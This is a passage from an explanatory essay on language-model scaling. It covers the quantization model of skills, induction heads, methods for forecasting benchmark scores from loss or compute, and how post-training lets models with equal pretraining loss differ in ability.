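If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice as many parameters learns twice as many skills. The loss then falls as a power law in model size, as in real scaling laws, and *a* corresponds to the floor.

This gives a rough idea of how many new skills a fall from 1.9 to 1.3 might bring. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. With that exponent and no floor on the loss, the number of skills grows by a factor of (1.9 / 1.3)^(1/0.083), or about 97. With a floor of 1.0 and the original Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.34, it grows by a factor of 25. So under this model, the number of skills grows dozens of times over, but the new skills are rarely needed. With the exponent of 0.083, a skill 97 times further down the list matters about 140 times less often. Many would be things like knowing the plot of an obscure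 novel, though a skill that is rarely needed in ordinary text can still be valuable, as most people would say finding security flaws in software is.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a network receives 100 random bits and has to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which three bits matter. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted curve. They had built the problem to fit their assumptions, so this result confirms only that the mechanism can produce a scaling law.

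The evidence from real language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run of each size, so some of the sudden drops could have been luck.

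In another test, the researchers tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's weights affected the prediction. Many groups had an obvious theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but a wide range of other results would have been too.

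*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts well how loss depends on model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes the Domino model as an alternative, which also treats skills as discrete but gives the same exponent for training time as for model size. It does not claim that the Domino model fully describes real scaling either.

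### An ability that shows on the loss curve

Occasionally one ability affects so many tokens that the loss curve visibly changes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found such a case when they studied 34 transformers at Anthropic for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Transformers are the networks behind nearly all large language models, and their attention heads select which earlier tokens to use. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

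Induction heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1 to 2 percent of the way through for large models. In the same short period, models got much better at using the preceding text to make predictions. The measure of this ability, a model's average loss on the 50th token of a passage minus its average loss on the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. It then stayed there for the rest of training, and it was about the same in models of very different sizes. Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, never gained much of this ability.

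During this period the loss fell faster for a while, making the only visible bump in a training curve that otherwise flattened steadily.

Two experiments support the idea that induction heads caused the improvement. In the first, the researchers changed the network design so that even a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the second, removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the only evidence is that induction heads formed at the same time as the improvement, and the researchers had as few as 15 training snapshots to judge the timing.

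Some predictions got worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it came up again. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

Repetition is common in almost all text, so learning to use it lowers the average loss a lot. Olsson and colleagues note that many abilities people find more interesting, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve." A visible bump therefore shows that an ability is widely used, but a model can learn something important without one. The researchers' own measure of how much a model benefits from earlier text also misses some differences in ability. The benefit was about the same in small and large models, yet GPT-3 could use solved examples in a prompt that only confused the smallest model in its family.

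### Newer tests of sudden learning

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for sudden learning where the loss curve is smooth. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each token of the answers. Grouping tokens whose losses fell at similar times separated the digit positions, but it didn't reveal when the model learned to carry a one to the next column. The researchers then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's weights had moved. The best group they found this way consisted almost entirely of tokens that involved carrying, and many groups showed sudden improvements after the overall loss had leveled off. Using the same method on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they found sudden improvements in grammar, for example in predicting "to" and "from" after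 a clause.

Two other papers report changes that the overall loss doesn't show. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that OLMoE, an open language model, moved from memorizing examples to generalizing at different times for different groups of data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found an abrupt change in the vocabulary statistics of small models that was not apparent in their loss curves.

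*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test on ordinary language models. It used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs at the smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

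The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Since probability is continuous, strict grading can't explain the jump. The copies were 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the jump happened within less than 1 percent of the training run.

Baherwani and colleagues also found out what had changed inside the models. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could, so it seems to have lacked only the right attention patterns. The researchers regard this as support for the quantization model. But their tasks were simple, their largest model had fewer than half a billion parameters, and they say it is still unclear whether more sophisticated abilities develop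 the same way.

The quantization model treats skills as independent, although many skills build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revised it to allow for this. In their version, the time a network needs to learn a skill depends on how common the skill is and on how difficult it is given what the network has already learned:

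learning time ∝ difficulty / frequency

A network can therefore learn a rare skill before a common one if it already has most of what the rare skill requires. For example, a network may learn to compute eighth powers much more easily once it has learned to square numbers.

Minniti and colleagues first checked that sudden steps add up to a smooth curve, using 64 odd-or-even tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. The network learned each task abruptly, but the average loss fell over a period about 23 times as long as a typical single task took. More common tasks generally came first. They then gave networks pairs of tasks in which one built on the other. When the two were about equally common, the networks learned the simpler task first and could build on it. When the advanced task was five times as common, they mostly learned that one first, apparently by a more direct route. So the mix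 of training data can affect the order in which skills appear, and possibly how a network carries them out. Minniti and colleagues have tested this only on artificial tasks and on a transformer that turns numerals into English words. The skills involved in those cases can be listed, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

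## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Developers can often forecast a model's score on a particular benchmark, though nobody can list the skills that a fall in loss will bring. They usually train a series of small models and fit a scaling law to the results, which predicts the loss of the large model they plan to build. They then fit a second curve, from loss to benchmark score, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

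The second curve is usually S-shaped. Weak models score no better than guessing, very good ones get nearly every question right, and the score climbs in between.

### One fall in loss on three tests

For a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25 percent, the curve is

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k × (L − m)))

L is the loss. The midpoint m is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets the steepness. Suppose k is 10 and m is 1.6. At a loss of 1.9 the exponent is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the score comes to 28.6 percent. At a loss of 1.3 the exponent is −3, and the score is 96.4 percent. The midpoint makes a great difference:

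| Midpoint of the test | Score at a loss of 1.9 | Score at a loss of 1.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 96.4% | 99.99% | 4 |
| 1.6 | 28.6% | 96.4% | 68 |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 4 |

When loss falls from 1.9 to 1.3, a model's benchmark score barely rises if the sigmoid relating score to loss has its midpoint at 2.2, because the score was already near its maximum at 1.9. If the midpoint is 1.0, the score is still close to chance at a loss of 1.3.

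A developer may not be able to locate the midpoint from small models. If the developer's best small model has a loss of 2.2, it will score 25.2 percent on the test with a midpoint of 1.6 and 25.0 percent on the one with a midpoint of 1.0. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift a score by about 1.4 points, so the developer can't tell whether the score will later rise by 68 points or by 4. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.05 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 9 points.

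*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the method assumes that average loss is enough to predict the score on every task, and that an S-curve of this kind describes the relationship well. The 2.2-nat threshold that Du and colleagues found could be where the bottom of such a curve first rises above the noise.

### Forecasts from small models

The best-known early forecast, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), went straight from compute to score. OpenAI wanted to know how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before training finished, it registered predictions based on models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

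−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−b)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training compute, and a and b are fitted constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were good for all but the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

However, the six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. The logarithm of a pass rate of zero is infinite, so the method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had scored worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

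Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried both steps on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their curve for the share of wrong answers was

error = u − v × e^(−γL)

with u, v and γ fitted. It has the lower bend of an S but not the upper one, so it suits tests on which models are still far from perfect. Using runs that took 20 times less compute, they predicted the largest model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Individual tasks were harder to predict. They had also chosen the 17 from a list of 46 because a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance on each of them. These were tests whose scores had clearly begun to rise.

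*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much longer extrapolation, which Meta made for its 405-billion-parameter model. Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers from runs that used up to 10²² operations, about 1/3,800 of what the big model would use. It then used an S-curve to convert this loss to a score, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The S-curve required less extrapolation than the loss did, because Meta also fitted it to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. The published result covers only this benchmark.

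Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion. Training the small models took about 1 percent of the compute used for the two large ones. Like Meta, the researchers used the loss on correct answers instead of the loss on ordinary text. For example, one question describes a woman trying to wash a dog and asks what happens next. They measured each model's loss per byte on the right ending, in which she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and counted the question as correct if this ending had a lower loss than the three wrong ones. Asking for the letter of the answer wouldn't have worked, since models learn to do that only at several billion parameters.

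The forecasts for both large models were within two points of the actual scores on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and were off by about four points on average. ARC Challenge was among the worst, with a relative error of 17 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Loss measured on a test's own answers does not always predict its score better than ordinary loss on web pages. When Bhagia and colleagues used web-page loss instead, that ARC Challenge error fell to 1.4 percent, but the error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.7 to 5 percent.

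### Going straight from compute to score

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step, and the second can magnify the errors of the first, as with the 0.05 nats near the midpoint. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed leaving out the loss, much as OpenAI had done. They worked at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 runs altogether. Their law is

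−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, Q follows an S-curve.

They fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, and the two-step S-curve had an average error of 4.7.

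That comparison seems to cover only five of the twelve benchmarks. The averages reported for the direct law almost exactly match its separate errors on five multiple-choice tests, but not its errors on all twelve benchmarks. The comparison therefore probably provides no evidence about code or math.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted scores directly from model size and data. Their task was harder because their target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in their ladder, compared with 6.7 times for Krajewski and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored less than five points above chance, which removes the flat part of the curve, and they kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. The two results don't settle which method is better in general.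 When the extrapolation is short and the score rises steadily, predicting the loss first seems unnecessary.

The direct law still implies a relationship between loss and score. If the removable loss L − E also falls as a power of compute, with an exponent β, then substituting one law into the other gives

−ln Q ∝ (L − E)^(α/β)

Suppose the floor E is 1.0 and the two exponents are equal. The fall from 1.9 to 1.3 cuts the removable loss to a third, so ln Q also shrinks to a third, and the new score is the cube root of the old one. A score of 0.1 percent becomes 10 percent, 5 becomes 37, 50 becomes 79, and 90 becomes 97. The gain is largest, at 38 points, when the model starts at 19 percent. Other assumptions about the floor and exponents would give different gains, but the model would still gain more on a test it had partly mastered than on one it had nearly finished.

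Apple's results also depended on the training text. When Apple trained the same kind of models only on web pages from C4, their scores on general questions still followed the law, but they did no better than chance on code and math.

### Problems that small models can't solve

Most of these forecasts concern multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied math problems that require the model to write its own solution. They gave Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded, for k up to 10,000. Making many attempts can reveal a success rate far too low to see in one.

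A law based on compute gave reliable forecasts only if the largest model used for fitting had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Another law was based on the probability that each model gave to the written reference solutions. Its fitted constants stayed nearly the same even when the researchers fitted it only to models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate than those of the other laws.

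The fitted compute law for GSM8K levels off at a single-attempt pass rate of about 14 percent, however much compute the model gets. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on that test in 2023, though its training data included some of GSM8K's practice problems. The 14 percent ceiling must therefore come from Pythia's training or from the fit, rather than from a limit on language models in general.

In Delphi, a newer series of models, loss was much easier to predict than GSM8K scores. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers used runs that took 300 times less compute to predict the loss of their largest model, with 25 billion parameters, and their preregistered prediction was accurate to within 0.2 percent. That model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that an S-curve fitted to the scores of smaller Delphi models predicted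 a score 12 points too low, even when the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute. Most of the smaller models solved between 0.5 and 2 percent of the problems, so their scores showed little trend to extrapolate.

Their solution was to make the test easier by degrees. They showed the models part of a worked solution, for example with half of its words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. Small models that had been failing almost everything now got some problems right. The researchers fitted one S-curve to all the results, in which the score depends on

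β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help. More help acts like more compute, so models with hints stand in for larger models without them. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original test.

For Delphi, the most accurate form of help was mixing each small model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. This method predicted the target's score to within 3 points, using only models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute. Across several model families and three hard tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary curve was sometimes far off. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a model that scored 12 percent.

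Random variation between training runs also affected the predictions. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs with different random seeds for nearly every compute budget. When they used only the original run at each budget, their mean error for Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

### Using other tests instead of loss

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used scores on other benchmarks instead of loss, which avoided comparing losses between developers. They collected the results of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests and looked for a few underlying factors. One factor, close to an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 percent. Within each family, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but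 families reached different levels of it with the same compute.

The researchers then fitted S-curves to weaker models' scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and used the curves to predict the scores of stronger models. The table shows the typical errors in points, converted from the squared errors they reported.

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from other benchmarks |
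|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

These jumps could therefore be partly predicted, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. With data from dozens of models instead of about five, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but continuous rises. An error of 10 points is still large on such a steep curve, since it could be the difference between a model that fails most problems and one that solves half.

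Ruan and colleagues also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. On the AgentBench benchmark, the typical error was under 2 points, although the test group had only two models. Scores on programming problems were the most useful predictor. To guard against choosing a formula that fit by chance, they registered predictions for future models and checked them four months later on 20 new ones.

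Such relationships can change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods. It fits S-curves to earlier generations of models and checks them on later ones. For most tasks, the best score at a given amount of compute hardly changed, but for mathematical reasoning it kept rising, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low.

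### How many tests scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had picked 17. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped late, scattered widely, or showed no trend.

The choice of test text could even reverse a conclusion. CoQA tests how well a model answers questions in a conversation. When the researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama seemed to do better on CoQA at a given loss than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models did better at a given loss, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same. The gain on a test when loss falls from 1.9 to 1.3 may therefore depend on which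 text the loss is measured on, as well as on what the model has been trained on.

The 39 percent figure depends on Lourie and colleagues' definition of a predictable task, which is one whose score follows a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Under this definition, a task that follows a clean S-curve with a late rise counts as irregular. That label fits if one has only models on the flat part of the curve, but not if one has models on both sides of the bend.

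Some of the failures also come from how the studies were designed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one in another study with a wider range. CommonsenseQA scores followed a smooth curve in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices.

Noise accounts for more of the forecast errors. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss on each test fluctuated near the end of training, and found that tests with larger fluctuations had larger forecast errors (correlation 0.82). *Signal and Noise* (2025) found a similar pattern when it predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, and it reduced the noise by keeping only the more informative parts of MMLU. A forecast can't be reliably accurate to one point if the model's score moves by three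 points between one saved copy and the next.

Tuning the small models too little can also hide a trend. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate in models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With only 4 combinations of settings per size, they couldn't see even the scaling law for loss. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes them too little may wrongly conclude that the scaling law doesn't hold.

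These replies are good, but they defend only some forecasts. Developers can fairly choose tests this way, because they can check in advance whether a test is noisy or whether a small model beats chance on it. The choice limits their forecasts to tests that already give clear results. Someone who needs to forecast a particular dangerous ability can't switch to one that is easier to predict.

Measuring loss on more relevant text is another possible remedy, with mixed results. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests. Loss on web pages had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, and a weighted loss on worked solutions did no better, at 0.33. A combination of 80 measures of each model's predictions on such solutions, learned from other tests, reached 0.81. These measures included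 how often the correct next token was among the model's top few predictions and how well it predicted rare tokens. The 18 models came from six families and had different post-training, so the low correlation for loss doesn't apply to base models trained on the same text. In a separate experiment that followed models through training, similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting performance at 18 times the compute.

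### Tasks that nobody has a test for

A developer can forecast a score on a known benchmark if smaller models have begun to improve on it, and sometimes a little earlier with hints. None of these methods can forecast which new task will become possible, because each requires an existing test. For example, if lower loss will let a model find a kind of software flaw that no one has thought to test for, the developer has no small-model scores to fit and no midpoint to estimate.

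Writing the test first is a partial answer. Hints require a correct, readable solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become difficult to build as models improve. They suggest that a hint for a long task could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish, but they haven't tried this.

Even when a test for an ability exists, it is hard to tell which of several weak models is closest to gaining that ability. The same researchers compared seven models that each solved between 1.7 and 3.0 percent of a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many disciplines. They ranked the models by average success and again by how many questions each solved at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. Ranking the models by their loss on the reference solutions did no better than chance.

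## Models with nearly the same loss and very different ability

OpenAI's o3 can solve much harder problems than GPT-4o, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. Kaplan uses them, among other examples, to argue that loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. To measure ability he uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these figures from his post:

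| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so the smaller numbers don't mean that Claude predicts text better.

Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reinforcement learning for reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 19 months of progress. Epoch AI's own scores are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so Anthropic's version of the index doesn't seem to exaggerate much.

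OpenAI measured only base models, as Cotra and Denain note, so the loss listed for o1 is that of its base model, not the model people use. We would expect the matching losses if OpenAI built o1 on the same base as GPT-4o and Anthropic built all three Sonnets on one base, but they don't prove it. If so, each group is close to a controlled experiment in which only the training after pretraining changed.

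OpenAI's loss also hardly changed over a longer period, between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This comparison is less certain than the one between GPT-4o and o3 because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period.

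### What GPT-4.5 gained from a lower loss

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve a model mainly by scaling up pretraining. Its developers judged it by its loss on code kept out of training, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. They trusted public benchmarks less because test questions often end up in training data.

GPT-4.5 is substantially more capable than GPT-4o, although its measured loss is only 0.028 nats lower. That difference raises the typical probability of the correct token from 0.405 to 0.416. GPT-4.5's AECI score is 10 points higher, a gain that would take about 20 months at the rate models without reasoning training had been improving.

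Reinforcement learning still seems to have added more. o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. If each thousandth of a nat added 0.36 points, as it did for GPT-4.5, o3's slightly lower loss would explain 0.7 points of that 22-point gap.

But the 10 points may not all come from the lower loss. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and OpenAI had time to improve its ordinary post-training. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, released four months after 3.5 Sonnet, scores 2.9 points higher at the same loss without any long reasoning, which suggests how much post-training can add. If OpenAI's post-training improved at a similar pace, it could account for more than half of GPT-4.5's gain.

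The 22-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because o3 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and so uses far more computation per question than GPT-4o. Training taught o3 to use that computation well, but part of the gain would disappear if a user cut the reasoning short.

The choice of benchmarks probably favors o3 too. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, and many benchmarks are made of such problems in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4.5 may have improved more at things the index hardly measures, such as recalling obscure facts or writing well. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, warns that different reasonable selections of benchmarks can emphasize or hide a model's strengths. It also notes that few models and tests link Anthropic's internal results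 to the public ones, which makes comparisons between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models less certain than comparisons within either company.

OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset it used to measure loss is small, so a difference of 0.002 may be noise. The dataset also contains only code, so GPT-4.5 may have improved more or less on other text.

It is also unclear how far the two kinds of gain add up:

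| | Base loss about 0.90 | Base loss about 0.876 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training | 127 (GPT-4o) | 137 (GPT-4.5) |
| Reasoning training | 149 (o3) | unknown |

If the gains from the better base and from o3's training were additive, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base with o3's training would score 159. The model would score higher if a better base also made reinforcement learning more effective. GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model with about the same base loss as GPT-4.5, but its score can't stand in for the missing table entry because it came out more than a year later and had newer post-training.

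### How reinforcement learning adds ability without lowering the loss

Even a loss measured after reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily be lower, because the two stages of training have different goals:

pretraining: minimize the average of −ln p(next token) over human text

reinforcement learning: maximize the average reward over the model's own answers

An invented example shows how far apart these goals can be. On a math forum, 90 percent of replies to a certain kind of question are quick guesses, of which 20 percent are right, and the other 10 percent are careful solutions, of which 80 percent are right. A good base model imitates both kinds of reply in the same proportions. It therefore gets

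0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

of the questions right. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the model comes to write a careful solution 95 percent of the time. Its score rises to 77 percent, although it is no better at either kind of reply than before.

Suppose someone then tests this model's predictions on the real forum, where nine replies in ten are guesses. The model assigns high probability to careful solutions, so its average loss at the point where a reply becomes either a guess or a careful solution rises from 0.33 to 2.70 nats. A perfect predictor of human text has to reproduce mistakes as often as people make them, but a useful assistant should avoid them.

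In practice the damage is usually smaller, because a model can learn to behave differently in a conversation than in the middle of a web page. But there is some evidence of a real conflict. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found that post-training made the model's probabilities for exam answers much less accurate.

Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This is probably because much of the remaining loss comes from arbitrary choices, such as what a programmer named a variable, which a model can't work out the way it can work out the answer to a hard math problem.

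A simple formula gives an idea of what reinforcement learning can get out of a base model. Many methods reward the model for correct answers and penalize it for drifting too far from the network it started as. If training could balance the two perfectly, each answer's new probability would be

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of being right by e^(1/β). For β = 0.2, that factor is 148:

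| Success rate of the base model | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

Reinforcement learning helps most on problems that the base model already solves occasionally, so a better base model can matter more after this training than before it. If one base model solves 1 percent of a set of hard problems and another solves 4 percent, the training widens the gap between them from 3 percentage points to 26. On easy problems, the same training nearly closes the gap.

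Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. It often stops short of the ideal balance, but it can also do better than the table predicts, because a model that has practiced on easier problems may start to solve harder ones. Still, the formula helps explain Pachocki's view that modern AI techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Kaplan's figures don't contradict this view, because a base model may contain an ability it rarely uses, and its loss doesn't show how much of that ability later training has brought out.

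### Nineteen open models

GPT-4o and o3 are a striking pair, but Kaplan could have picked striking pairs. Ivanov looked for the same effect in every open-weight reasoning model that had a public ECI score and a base model he could download. Leaving out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine, he had 19 models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a linear formula to their scores, base-model losses and release dates:

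ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date in years)

The constant c is the yearly gain in ability among models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models are released a year apart and their base models have equal loss, we would expect the newer one to score about 7 points higher.

Ivanov compared this with the pace of the best open reasoning models, which improved by 13.3 points a year by Epoch AI's method. The same method gives 16.6 points a year for the best models of all kinds. The gain at fixed loss is 52 percent of the open models' rate, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies, but he is uncertain that it does.

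Loss and release date together explain 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores (R² = 0.90). Correcting for the fact that three constants were fitted to only 19 models lowers R² only slightly, to 0.89. The result barely changed when Ivanov switched between loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text. This partly answers Ord's objection that OpenAI's chart measures loss on code while recent models train more on code. When Ivanov restricted the data more severely, for example to one developer's models, the estimate changed more, but its margin of error still included 52 percent.

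Ivanov's article doesn't give b, the number of points gained for a given fall in loss, but a rough estimate is possible. If 6.9 of the 13.3 points gained each year come at fixed loss, the other 6.4 or so come with falling loss. If the best open models' loss fell by 0.05 a year on Ivanov's scale, each fall of 0.01 would correspond to about 1.3 points. If their loss fell by 0.10 a year, it would correspond to half as many.

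The regression may also underestimate the effect of loss, because loss on a few collections of text is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is, and random error in a variable makes its effect look smaller. Newer models tend to have lower losses, so the regression would attribute some of the missing effect to release date. In that case, the true gain at fixed loss is less than 6.9 points a year.

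Release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and closer tuning to benchmarks. Developers of open models can also train on answers written by stronger closed models, which may raise their scores without changing the base model's loss. Leading companies can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy.

OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while the usual gain at fixed loss is about 7 points a year. That usual figure comes from Ivanov, and it leaves out the one-time jump from adding reasoning training because all 19 of his models already had it. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* supports the idea of such a jump. It points out that progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once for OpenAI, in 2024, and once for Anthropic, in late 2025, and suggests that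 each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The explanation is harder to test for Anthropic, because its losses began to fall faster soon afterward.

### Differences that arise during pretraining

Base models can also differ in ability at equal loss. The ones used to find the 2.2-nat threshold scored the same at equal loss, but they were all trained on the same text in much the same way.

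Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that models can differ in ability even when they have the same loss on the same text. They used simplified datasets on which several models could reach the lowest possible loss, then tested how well each model transferred to other tasks. Transfer improved, with no change in loss, when they trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm.

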